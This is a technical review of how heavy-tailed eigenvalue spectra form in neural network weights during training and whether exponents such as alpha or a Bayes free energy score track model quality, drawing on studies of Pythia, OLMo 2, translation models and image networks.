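In all three models, validation loss was lower at epoch 205 than at the selected epoch, which contradicts the study's claim that the model generalises best at the selected epoch. The rule found a point of diminishing returns, which could still be useful for saving computation. It is unclear whether the rule would find such a point in other models, and the study lists larger language models as future work.

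In the largest model, α rose between epoch 50 and the end of training while validation loss fell, so a rise in α does not always mean that the model is getting worse.

### Early signs in Pythia

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early public attempt to follow the weights of language models through training. It examined Pythia models at checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. This first post mostly describes the distribution of individual weights, which starts out Gaussian. In the attention query, key and value weights, the distribution changed quite suddenly to a more sharply peaked, heavier-tailed shape at about step 20,000 of 140,000. In the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, the change happened sooner, within the first few thousand steps, and was over by step 20,000.

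Individual weights and eigenvalues have separate distributions, so step 20,000 is not necessarily when α fell. In a follow-up post, Conjecture published animated histograms of singular values from a middle layer of a model then listed at 800 million parameters. A long tail formed rapidly at the start of training and then changed little. The histograms also showed more singular values near zero than a random matrix would have. Results were similar for other model sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters, and for models trained on a version of the data that still contained duplicate documents.

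These posts are useful mainly as history. They show that the tail forms early, but they describe its shape only from visual inspection and don't track a fitted α. The attention histograms also use the fused query, key and value block, which hides changes in single heads. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a tail that formed at step 200 would look the same as one that formed at step 900.

Conjecture also found that the overall size of the MLP weights grew quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined or levelled off. Weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero, may explain the later change. If all the weights change by the same factor, α stays the same, but the stopping rule for the translation models would be affected because it uses a fixed cutoff.

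### Attention heads and MLP blocks in OLMo 2

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) analysed the OLMo 2 family of open language models one attention head at a time. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion to 400 billion tokens. They also examined released models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens.

After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to develop a power-law tail, much as HTSR predicts. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they became more complicated, with isolated outliers and several narrow peaks. The spectra of the released models were complicated in the same way. Cruder measures also shifted at around 100 billion tokens. The overall size of the matrices peaked, and in some layers the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight, became unusually low.

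A narrow peak in the spectrum is a group of directions that the matrix stretches by nearly the same amount. A power law has no such groups, so a spectrum with several peaks has no single slope. The fitted α therefore depends on which peaks lie above the cutoff, and it can jump when a peak crosses the cutoff between checkpoints. The problem is worse for a head's query matrix, which has only 128 singular values in the one-billion-parameter model.

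The MLP blocks had a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens and stayed close to a power law at every larger training budget. But the KS distance from the fitted power law increased with more training, while the models' scores on language tasks improved. If a closer fit indicated a better model, the distance should have decreased as the scores improved.

Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. Performance kept improving long after the tail had formed, so the claim that a tail is not sufficient is well supported. Its necessity is harder to defend, because all their trained models had tails and they had no tail-free model for comparison.

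Each model from 20 to 400 billion tokens was also trained in a separate run, with its own complete learning-rate schedule that started with large updates and ended with small ones. In a 400-billion-token run, the updates would still be large at 20 billion tokens, so the spectrum at that point could differ from that of the finished 20-billion-token model. The 400-billion-token model also went over a sample of 100 billion tokens about four times, so some of its differences could come from repeated data. Like the MiniAlexNet experiment, this is a comparison of finished models, but here the amount of training varies.

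### Attention-output and MLP-output matrices

In Conjecture's histograms, the attention-output matrix changed much less than the others. This matrix combines the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer and adds the result to the network's running representation of the text. Its individual weights stayed mostly Gaussian throughout training, and its singular values developed only a small heavy tail. Conjecture had no explanation for this.

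In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained a series of 12-layer language models, each of which added a design change to the one before, and compared the attention-output and MLP-output matrices in the last layer. The MLP-output spectra differed more between designs, both in their final shape and in how their exponents changed between step 1,600 and the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the design changes, several of which altered the MLP pathway but not the role of the attention-output matrix.

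The attention-output matrix seems to be the less responsive of the two, although the studies measured different things. Conjecture found that it changed little over time within a model, and Liu and colleagues found that it varied little between designs. Their exponents are slopes of eigenvalue against rank, fitted to the largest eigenvalues, so a higher exponent means a lower α. With measurements at only two points, it is also impossible to tell whether an exponent levelled off or reversed between them.

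*Spectral Lens* is mostly about activations, whose exponents are a separate quantity from those of the weights, but one finding is relevant to the MiniAlexNet experiment. Liu and colleagues trained the same network designs with different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, and found that the activation spectra differed systematically even when the models had reached the same loss. In the one setting where they compared random seeds, the spectra were nearly identical. If batch size affects weight spectra similarly, two networks could have different weight exponents at the same loss.

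### The trajectories side by side

Only the translation models come with fitted values of α at several stages. For the others, the table describes the spectrum.

| Model | Matrix | Method | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 19.2 million parameters (*Early-stopping for Transformer model training*) | Value matrix, first encoder layer | Maximum likelihood, KS cutoff | α = 9.92 (epoch 1) | α = 2.44 (epoch 50) | α = 3.13 (epoch 200) |
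| Two translation models, 9.6 million parameters (same study) | Value matrix, first encoder layer | Maximum likelihood, KS cutoff | α fluctuates | α settles between 2 and 3 (about epoch 50) | α still mostly between 2 and 3 |
| Pythia, 800 million parameters (Conjecture) | Combined query, key and value weights; MLP | Histograms of singular values | Close to Gaussian, then a rapidly forming tail | Heavy tail | Little further change |
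| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters (Borodin and colleagues) | Query matrices of single heads | Spectrum plots, KS distance | Random at initialisation | Tail forming (20 billion tokens) | Outliers and several peaks (100 billion tokens and above) |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters (Borodin and colleagues) | MLP | Spectrum plots, KS distance | Random at initialisation | Power-law tail (20 billion tokens) | Power-law tail with a worse fit (400 billion tokens) |

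The timing is clearest in the translation models, where most of the fall in α happened in about the first eighth of training. But these models made 205 passes over the same small dataset, whereas large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so the same fraction may not apply to them. In OLMo 2, the tail had formed by 20 billion tokens. That is only 0.5% of the 4 trillion tokens used to train the released one-billion-parameter model, but it is already 20 tokens per parameter. In small networks that grok, however, the most important change comes long after this early stage.

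α falls steeply early in training, when the loss is also falling fastest, so any skill that appears then will appear while α is falling, whether or not the skill and the fall in α are connected.

### Learning that leaves the spectrum unchanged

A network can still learn a great deal after α has levelled off. Borodin and colleagues continued training OLMo 2 models on specialised text, such as mathematics or instructions. The models became much better at mathematics, but their singular values hardly changed. The training mainly changed the corresponding singular vectors, U and V.

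A transplant experiment confirmed this. In each attention and MLP matrix of a model with extra mathematical training, the experiment kept the new singular vectors but restored the singular values from before that training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, stayed the same. The small changes in the spectrum therefore contributed nothing measurable to the new skill, and an exponent computed from the spectrum would not have reflected that skill.

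The singular values still matter. When Borodin and colleagues randomly reassigned all the singular values of each matrix among its directions, performance dropped almost to zero, but reassigning only those in the bulk did little harm. Performance therefore depends on keeping the largest singular values with their original directions. This fits the finding by Thamm and colleagues that learning is concentrated in these values.

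They also tested whether the exponents could identify the heads that mattered for mathematics. They reset heads to their earlier state in different orders and measured how quickly accuracy declined. With a useful ordering, the rate of decline should differ greatly depending on whether the most or the least important heads are reset first. In the one-billion-parameter model, ordering the heads by how much accuracy changed when each was reset alone gave a difference of 19.1 on their scale, while ordering them by KS distance gave 0.9 and a random order gave 0. Ordering by α also did little better than chance.

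These experiments cover a late stage of training, when the learning rate started at a tenth of its earlier peak and decreased to zero. Larger updates might have changed the singular values more. The experiments also don't show whether a head's spectrum changes when the head acquires a skill earlier in training, while the spectrum's tail is still forming.

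## What causes the heavy tail to form?

Whether α can reflect an early skill depends on what makes the tail form. Researchers have proposed four explanations: learned signals push eigenvalues out of the bulk, noise in the training updates amplifies some weights far more than others, training constrains the eigenvectors, or a layer inherits the tail from correlations in its data. Nobody has established which of these matters most in a large network, and several may act together. Small experiments have produced heavy tails without gradient noise and without correlated inputs, so neither is necessary.

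### Signals that escape the bulk

Take a very large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its eigenvalues run from 0 to 4. Now add a signal, s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. The signal stretches inputs along the direction v by a factor of s and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to v. One might expect the largest eigenvalue to rise steadily with s. Instead it stays at 4 until s reaches 1, and then leaves the bulk:

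λ_max = (s + 1/s)² for s > 1.

The largest eigenvalue is 6.25 at s = 2 and 11.1 at s = 3. This sudden departure is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. The squared overlap between the top eigenvector and the signal direction (0 if the two are perpendicular, 1 if they coincide) is 0 below the same threshold and 1 − 1/s² above it. So a matrix can contain a weak signal that neither its largest eigenvalue nor its top eigenvector reveals.

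For a matrix with N rows and D columns, whose entries have variance σ²/D, the threshold is

s = r^(1/4) σ, where r = N/D.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, work out when a network crosses this threshold during training. In their simplest model, a linear network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), whose weight matrix is W* = uvᵀ. The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussian numbers in unlimited supply. Each step of gradient descent then moves the student's weights a fraction η, the learning rate, of the way towards the teacher's:

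W_new = (1 − η)W + ηW*.

After t steps, the initial random weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − η)^t, and the teacher's share has grown to 1 − (1 − η)^t. Putting these into the threshold formula and solving for t gives the time of the transition:

t_c = ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ_W) / (−ln(1 − η)),

where σ_W sets the size of the initial weights. With half as many rows as columns and σ_W = 1, the eigenvalue escapes after about 6 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 61 steps at 0.01. With σ_W = 10 there is more noise to overcome, and the transition at a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 21 steps.

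The student's distance from the teacher shrinks by the same factor at every step, before and after the transition at t_c. An eigenvalue can therefore appear abruptly without an abrupt change in the loss.

The transition also occurs in nonlinear networks, but at different thresholds. In the example above, the smallest learning rate that releases an eigenvalue in one step rises from 0.46 to 1.25 with the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero.

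But the BBP transition explains isolated spikes, not a tail. In the linear model, the bulk eventually shrinks to nothing and a single eigenvalue remains. A tail of several hundred eigenvalues would need signals of many different strengths, and a theory would still have to explain why those strengths follow a power law. Park and colleagues do describe a power-law spectrum, but it develops at learning rates so large that training is unstable or the isolated eigenvalues are unrelated to the signal.

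### Noise that multiplies

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes the updates noisy. Theorists often treat this noise as something added to each update. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, showed that it also multiplies the weights. For least-squares regression with a single weight w, an input x and a target y, one step of SGD is

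w_new = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

The factor in brackets varies from step to step because the examples vary. It usually shrinks the weight, but an unusually large x can make the factor bigger than 1 in absolute value, and then the weight grows. Several such examples in a row compound the growth.

Suppose that a weight doubles with probability 1/5 at each step and halves with probability 4/5. It mostly shrinks, but the chance that it ever reaches 2^k times its starting size is (1/4)^k. The chance of growing by a factor of t therefore falls as t^(-2), a power law. The added term ηxy supplies new weights to amplify, which keeps the process going. In general, the tail index μ is the positive number for which the average of |a|^μ equals 1, where a is the random factor that multiplies the weight at each step. Here, 1/5 · 2² + 4/5 · (1/2)² = 1, so μ = 2.

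Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that least-squares SGD always ends up with heavy-tailed weights if the inputs can take any value. They prove the same for many other problems and optimisers whose updates bring different weight settings closer together on average but sometimes drive them apart. The tail index depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the data.

The gradient noise need not be heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) examined it with four methods and found light tails in every case tested. The paper notes that the weights can still be heavy-tailed, since the repeated multiplication can produce the tail on its own.

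The theorem describes how large the weights become over a very long run at a fixed learning rate. This may have no bearing on α, which describes the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum at any one time. For instance, if the noise multiplied a whole matrix by one random factor, each weight would have a heavy-tailed distribution over time, but α would never change.

Independent heavy-tailed weights would give a heavy-tailed spectrum, but trained weights are not independent, and most are not heavy-tailed. Hodgkinson and colleagues, including the two researchers who proposed the multiplicative-noise theory, now regard this as a mismatch between theory and observation. They add that the mechanism, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. It is an open question whether some version of it could act on the eigenvalues while leaving the individual weights light-tailed.

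### Tails without gradient noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) more directly challenge the idea that gradient noise causes heavy tails. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, they removed sampling noise by computing every gradient on the full training set, and still obtained heavy tails. The first version of the paper was titled *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*.

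Their student is a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units. The teacher's output depends on only one direction in the input, and the inputs are uncorrelated. They trained the first layer with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients.

Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In this network the gradient is close to a rank-one matrix, so the signs form a coherent pattern and the small changes add up along one direction. A perfect rank-one pattern of +1s and −1s in a 1,500 × 1,000 matrix has a singular value of about 1,225, while the largest singular value of the initial random matrix is about 70. Weights have a typical size of 1, so moving each one by 0.06 in this pattern is enough to produce a singular value as large as the initial matrix's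 largest.

Whether a tail followed, and how soon, depended strongly on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Spike after the first step? | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | By step 10 |
| 0.2 | Yes | Beginning around step 50 |
| 0.1 | Yes | By step 10,000 |
| 0.01 | No | By about step 1,000,000 |

The jump between learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1 may look larger than it is, because the published spectra for 0.1 are only from steps 1, 100 and 10,000. At 0.2, the bulk began to decay at step 5, after the spike appeared and before the tail did, which matches the order of the 5+1 phases. Kothapalli and colleagues also trained the image networks VGG11 and ResNet18 with full-batch Adam and found heavy tails in selected layers after 10 steps, so a tail can form long before the training loss is low.

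It is less clear how one spike becomes a tail. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) proves that a spike alone does not produce one. If every gradient has the same rank-one pattern, Adam's updates keep that pattern, so the spike may grow but the rest of the spectrum does not spread out. For a tail to form, later gradients must involve other directions. Liu, who also worked on the earlier paper, measured such spreading before tails appeared but did not derive it from the training equations.

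Across 330 full-batch runs, Liu fitted a formula for the time τ at which the tail appears:

τ ≈ C · Δ^(-0.63) · d^0.77,

where Δ is the gap between the spike and the bulk after the first step, d is the number of inputs and C is a constant. Doubling the gap shortens the wait by about 35 per cent, and doubling d lengthens it by about 70 per cent. The formula accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation among runs in which a tail appeared. Liu's definition of a tail is generous, however. It allows a KS distance of up to 0.35.

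The choice of optimiser seems to matter. In Liu's runs, Adam and a close variant produced heavy tails, but plain gradient descent never did. Kothapalli and colleagues did get heavy tails from plain gradient descent, after 10 steps at a learning rate of 2,000, so the results may differ because of the learning rates tried or the definition of a tail. Adam rescales the update to each weight, which gives small gradients almost as much influence as large ones, but this alone does not seem to explain the tails. SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and so equalises them completely, produced no tails in Liu's runs.

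*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar contrast on another teacher-student task. Gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged, SGD produced one spike, and Adam produced a heavy tail. The three runs used different learning rates, and the Adam run used small batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect. With a teacher that depended on five directions, the trained matrix had five outliers and a heavy-tailed bulk, with many more than five eigenvalues in the tail. The study also reports that the top 100 eigenvectors aligned with the teacher's directions, but those 100 would include any outliers, so this does not show that the rest of the tail carries information about the teacher.

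Spikes in the weights can also affect the spectrum of a layer's outputs. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) proves that a single large gradient step changes the tail of the feature spectrum in two-layer networks.

Gradient noise may still play a role in ordinary training. MiniAlexNet's spectra were heavier-tailed when it was trained with smaller batches, which make gradients noisier.

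### Constrained eigenvectors

Hodgkinson and colleagues take a different approach. They do not follow training step by step, but ask what kind of matrix it is likely to end with. They assume that training strikes a compromise between a low loss and staying close to the initial distribution of parameters. Formally, it picks the distribution q that minimises

(average loss under q) + τ · KL(q‖π),

where π is the initial distribution, KL measures how far q has moved from it, and τ, here a temperature, sets the price of moving. This is entropic regularization. It is an assumption about what noisy training achieves, not a consequence of SGD's update rule.

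They then separate a network's features, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer, from the weights that use them, and apply the compromise to both. The result favours features with a high marginal likelihood, meaning features that fit the data well when one averages over possible final-layer weights. For squared error, this gives a feature matrix M, which records how similar the network's features are for each pair of examples, the probability density

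q(M) ∝ (det M)^(-a) · exp(−b · tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M),

where Σ comes from the labels, π(M) is the density before training, and a and b are positive constants.

To get a spectrum from this, one rewrites M in terms of its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors can point anywhere, the rewriting introduces a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair of eigenvalues. The factor is zero when two eigenvalues coincide, and this is where eigenvalue repulsion comes from. In a diagonal matrix, by contrast, the eigenvectors are fixed, the eigenvalues are just the numbers on the diagonal, and there is no repulsion. Hodgkinson and colleagues cover the cases in between by using

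|λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/N)

for a matrix with N eigenvalues. The parameter κ measures how much freedom the eigenvectors have. For a matrix built from 100 × 100 blocks, each of size 10 × 10, their formulas give these values:

| Structure of the matrix | κ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 |
| Blocks on the diagonal only, all sharing the same eigenvectors | 0.1 |
| Blocks on the diagonal only, otherwise unrestricted | 9 |
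| Eigenvectors composed from a 10 × 10 and a 100 × 100 matrix | 10.1 |
| No structure | 1,000 |

Strong repulsion holds the eigenvalues together in a bulk with a sharp edge. When the repulsion weakens, each eigenvalue varies more independently, and a few can fall far from the bulk. The resulting spectra form the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur family. They approach the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law as κ approaches infinity, and their tails get heavier as κ approaches zero. For the feature matrix, the tail exponent is 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1), where γ is a shape parameter between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2 this is 1 + κ/2, so κ = 2 gives an exponent of 2.

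Hodgkinson (2023) explains in *Overparameterization and the Power Law Paradigm* that a network whose feature matrix is nearly singular must change its weights a lot to fit the data. Very small eigenvalues in the features therefore become very large ones in the weights. For weight matrices, the theory predicts a power law multiplied by an exponential, so a pure power law with a single α would only approximate part of the tail.

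Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the family to a fully connected layer of MiniAlexNet trained with different batch sizes. The spectra with the lightest tails needed no finite κ, and the heavier ones had fitted κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. They trained every network to a loss below 0.01, which makes it less likely that the heavier tails merely reflect more training.

The fits show that the family is flexible enough to describe real spectra. They are weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because κ was adjusted to match each spectrum. A stronger test would measure the structure of the eigenvectors, calculate κ from it and then predict the tail. The family also conflicts with the eigenvalue spacings that Thamm and colleagues measured. In a matrix with 200 eigenvalues, κ = 1.9 gives a power κ/N of less than 0.01, so neighbouring eigenvalues should hardly repel each other, but in trained networks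 they repel as strongly as in a random matrix. The family may therefore capture the overall shape of a spectrum but not its fine structure.

### Tails inherited from data

Heavy tails also occur in matrices that don't come from neural networks. Latent semantic analysis, an older text-analysis method, counts how often each word occurs in each document and computes the singular values of the resulting table to find words that often occur together. Calculation Consulting's *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a set of slides from Martin's firm, gives α = 2.2 for such a table made from newsgroup posts and describes the power-law fit as great. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers have almost the same exponent.

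The slide gives no comparison with other distributions. A few common words also make up much of any text, which makes word counts very uneven, so the tail may come from the size of individual entries and not from words occurring together. Shuffling the table's entries would distinguish these two explanations. Either way, the example supports the slide's conclusion that SGD is not the only source of heavy tails.

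A network can inherit a heavy tail from its data only if the correlations in the data carry over to its matrices. Hodgkinson and colleagues show how this can happen for feature matrices. Suppose the feature matrix would be M if the data were uncorrelated, and correlations with covariance Σ change it to Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2). If Σ has a power-law tail and M has a sufficiently lighter one, the new matrix has the same exponent as Σ.

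Different architectures trained on the same dataset have different exponents, so Hodgkinson and colleagues think that the architecture, and not only the data, must contribute to the heavy tail. The final layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, for example, differ by about 0.5 in α, although both networks were trained on ImageNet. Some of that gap could come from the layers' different shapes. The experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues are clearer evidence that heavy tails don't require correlated data, because the inputs were uncorrelated.

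### Consequences for interpreting α

Either optimisation or data statistics can produce a heavy tail on its own, so a heavy tail in a layer doesn't show that the layer has learned any particular algorithm. Kothapalli and colleagues trained student networks that had only a single direction to learn. Over a range of learning rates, the networks' first layers still had α between 2 and 2.5, similar to layers of large networks that perform far more complicated tasks.

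An isolated eigenvalue is potentially more informative, because the BBP transition ties it to a direction. When the right answer isn't known in advance, Park and colleagues suggest training the network from several random initialisations and comparing the top eigenvectors. If the task produced the isolated eigenvalue, the top eigenvectors should agree across runs, whereas eigenvectors from the random bulk should not. This comparison is harder in hidden layers, because each run arranges the hidden units differently. It also requires the eigenvectors, which α does not include.

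If the optimiser causes the heavy tail, α can change for reasons unrelated to skill. Multiplicative noise depends on the learning rate and batch size, and in the full-batch experiments, changing the learning rate a hundredfold made the tail appear at about step 1,000,000 instead of step 10. A tail inherited from the data would probably appear in many matrices at once, because all the heads in a layer receive the same input. A fall in α in only one head would be harder to explain by either the optimiser or the data.

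The eigenvector theory connects α with structure, but very different structures can have similar values of κ, such as 9 and 10.1 in the table. A low κ would indicate that something constrains the eigenvectors, but not what.

A matrix's spectrum is also hard to interpret when two matrices act in succession with nothing nonlinear between them. Liu points out that if A acts first and B second, replacing A with SA and B with BS⁻¹, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the product BA unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but the spectrum of each matrix can be completely different. The query and key matrices of an attention head form such a pair if the model applies no position encoding between them. The α of a head's query matrix could then change while the head attends to the same tokens as before. The QK matrix avoids this ambiguity because it is the product itself.

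## Do the exponents measure how well trained a model is?

α can tell a badly trained network from a well-trained one of the same design. It is much worse at ranking good networks, and between different designs it can point the wrong way. Other scores based on the same eigenvalues sometimes do better, and one of them follows the test loss of language models through training almost perfectly. That match is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly anything that changes steadily during a run will track the loss.

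### Comparisons between finished models

Martin and colleagues make the main case that the exponents measure how well trained a model is. They computed several quantities from the weights of hundreds of published image and language models and compared them with the test accuracies others had reported. They trained no models themselves and had no access to the data.

α describes the shape of a spectrum, and doubling every weight in a layer leaves it unchanged. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the sum of the eigenvalues (the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix) describe its scale, and the same doubling makes both four times as large. Martin and colleagues also use weighted alpha, which mixes shape and scale:

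α̂ = average over layers of α · log λ_max.

With α = 3 and λ_max = 100, a layer contributes 6 to the average (using base-10 logarithms). Doubling the layer's weights raises this to 7.8, even though the shape of the spectrum stays the same. If a normalisation step follows the layer, the network's output stays the same too. When λ_max is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a heavier tail raises α̂ instead of lowering it.

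Weighted alpha ranked models best in the largest series that Martin and colleagues tabulate, 19 versions of the image network ResNet. It ordered about 162 of the 171 pairs of models correctly by accuracy, against about 153 for either of the scale measures. For the VGG and DenseNet series, however, λ_max alone predicted the reported errors more closely. The plain average of α was worse at predicting such rankings, but Martin and colleagues recommend it for the coarser task of separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones, where the scale measures can give spurious results.

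Small series make the correlations look stronger than they are. Weighted alpha and the scale measures ranked every model correctly in one ResNet series of five models and in the DenseNet series of four. The models in such a series differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with depth would also have ranked them correctly.

Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026. They used the old weights of three model families from the original study, then the current weights from torchvision, a standard library of image models. The table gives rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. A lower measured value is supposed to mean a better model, so every correlation should be negative.

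| Models | α | Weighted alpha | λ_max | Sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, old weights | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| Current models without dropout, excluding vision transformers | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Current models with dropout before the final layer | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.77 | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0.17 |

(Dropout switches off a random part of the signals during training. Vision transformers apply the transformer architecture to images.)

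Weighted alpha and the scale measures predicted accuracy very well on the old weights but failed on most of the current ones. Among the ResNets, the correlation between weighted alpha and accuracy went from −1.00 to −0.20. The architecture is the same, so newer training methods probably weakened the correlation. Wilson and colleagues suggest that heavy tuning for accuracy may have over-regularised the weights. α itself did badly even on the old weights, where a higher α went with higher accuracy in three of the four groups.

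Weighted alpha fails partly because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the pooled data. Among the current models without dropout, seven families have more than one member. Weighted alpha correlates negatively with accuracy in five of them, as HTSR predicts, but the pooled correlation is 0.53. This can happen if the more accurate families also have larger weighted alphas for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the shapes of their layers or the overall size of their weights.

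Comparing models only within a family avoids the paradox but leaves very few models to compare. The Wide ResNet family has two models, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. Even within families, the correlation for α has the wrong sign in five of the seven.

### A score from the final layer

The score that Wilson and colleagues compute from the final layer's eigenvalues comes from Bayesian statistics and doesn't require a power law.

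Let Φ be the signals that enter the final layer (the features, with one row for each training example), W the final layer's weights, and Y the correct outputs. The marginal likelihood of the features is the probability of Y when the final weights come at random from a Gaussian distribution, and the Bayes free energy is minus its logarithm. For squared error, and leaving out constants, the free energy is proportional to

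precision · Tr(YᵀK⁻¹Y) + ln det K,

where K is ΦΦᵀ plus a small amount of noise, and the precision sets how tightly the Gaussian clusters around zero. The first term is small when modest weights can turn the features into the right outputs. The second is small when the features could not easily have produced many other outputs instead.

The next step removes the data from the formula. Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training examples exactly, that it does so with the smallest final weights that work, and that the features have no more independent directions than the outputs. One can then recover Φ from W and Y. The first term turns into the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The second turns into minus the sum of their logarithms, plus a part that depends only on Y and is therefore the same for all models trained on the same data. For a layer with m outputs and so m eigenvalues,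 this leaves

F = ½ [ precision · mean(λ_i) − mean(ln λ_i) + ln(2π/precision) ].

The precision that minimises F is one divided by the mean eigenvalue. Substituting it gives

F = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of λ_i / geometric mean of λ_i),

which depends only on the shape of the spectrum. For the eigenvalues 9 and 1, the two means are 5 and 3, and the last term is 0.26. For two equal eigenvalues it is zero, its lowest possible value.

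An image network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly comes close to the exact fit that the derivation requires. A large language model usually doesn't fit its training text exactly, and its developers don't train it on squared error. Its final layer also has an output for each token in the vocabulary, and so more outputs than inputs, which is why Wilson and colleagues use a variant of the formula with WWᵀ. Any success with language models is therefore an empirical finding that the derivation only partly explains.

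On finished image models, the free energy did much better than α. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across the current models without dropout, and it was negative in six of the seven families. But this figure excludes the two classes of model where the free energy failed, with correlations of 0.00 for models with dropout before the final layer and 0.14 for vision transformers.

Wilson and colleagues suspect that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final layer, and that vision transformers do not divide cleanly into features and final weights. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their results for language models, because those are also transformers and they divide them at the same place.

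### Does a low free energy mean a heavy tail?

The paper's title, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, suggests that heavier tails should lower the free energy. In the version that depends only on shape, they raise it. If a whole spectrum followed a pure power law with exponent α, the last term of the formula would be

½ [ ln((α−1)/(α−2)) − 1/(α−1) ].

This is 0.04 at α = 4, 0.10 at α = 3 and 0.22 at α = 2.5, and it grows without limit as α approaches 2. Real spectra follow a power law at most in the tail, so these values indicate only the direction of the trend, which is the opposite of what HTSR predicts.

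Wilson and colleagues work instead with the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur family, where κ measures the freedom of the eigenvectors and another parameter, β, sets how soon the tail drops off exponentially. They prove that each κ has a best ratio of κ to β, at least when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Once a layer has reached that ratio, raising κ lowers the free energy. They call κ a heaviness parameter because raising it alone makes the tail heavier.

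But keeping the ratio fixed means raising β as well, and this reverses the effect. The mean eigenvalue then stays the same, and the variance of the eigenvalues, divided by the square of their mean, is

γ + 2γ/κ,

where γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows. A larger κ therefore makes the spectrum more even. With γ = 0.5, the relative variance is 1.0 at κ = 2 and 0.6 at κ = 10, and it approaches 0.5, the value for the Marchenko-Pastur law.

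Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which is the spectrum of an untrained layer, has the lowest free energy, but random weights don't fit a complicated training set. Among networks that do fit the data, those whose spectra stay closer to random have lower free energy. On this reading, a heavy tail is an unwanted effect of fitting difficult data, and if two networks fit the same data, the one with the less heavy tail is better.

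### Following the free energy through training

The strongest correlations come from single training runs. Wilson and colleagues computed the free energy of the final layer at successive checkpoints of two Pythia language models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They reported correlations of 0.986 and 0.965 between this free energy and the models' loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It is unclear from their wording whether the two figures are for the two models or for two ways of computing the free energy. The ratio of κ to β was close to its best value from early in training, and κ rose as the loss fell.

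Any two quantities that change steadily in one direction will be highly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Suppose a candle burns down by the same amount every ten minutes, while a cup of coffee loses a fifth of its remaining warmth in the same time. Over ten readings, the candle's height and the coffee's warmth have a correlation of 0.96, and their rank correlation is exactly 1. During training the loss falls, the tail of the spectrum forms and the weights grow, so a correlation of 0.98 is roughly what one would expect from many quantities that simply change steadily as training proceeds.

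A better test would compare changes between checkpoints. If the free energy measures quality, it should drop by more than usual when the loss does. One could also check whether the free energy predicts the loss better than the number of training steps does, since the number of steps is known without examining the weights.

Runs in which the model improves and then gets worse are more informative, because a measure that only rises or only falls can't track the reversal. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50 on two sets of small colour images for 200 epochs, continuing long after it had fitted the training images, and its test loss eventually rose. The free energy followed the test loss with correlations of 0.927 and 0.984.

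These correlations depend on a precision parameter that Wilson and colleagues set after the fact, to one divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error. If all the weights grow or shrink by a common factor c after this epoch, the part of the free energy that changes is c²/2 − ln c, which is lowest at c = 1. So if the weights change mainly in size, this choice puts the lowest free energy at the best epoch, whatever the test loss does at other epochs. The best ratio of κ to β depends on the same precision, so its agreement with the epoch of lowest test error is also largely built in.

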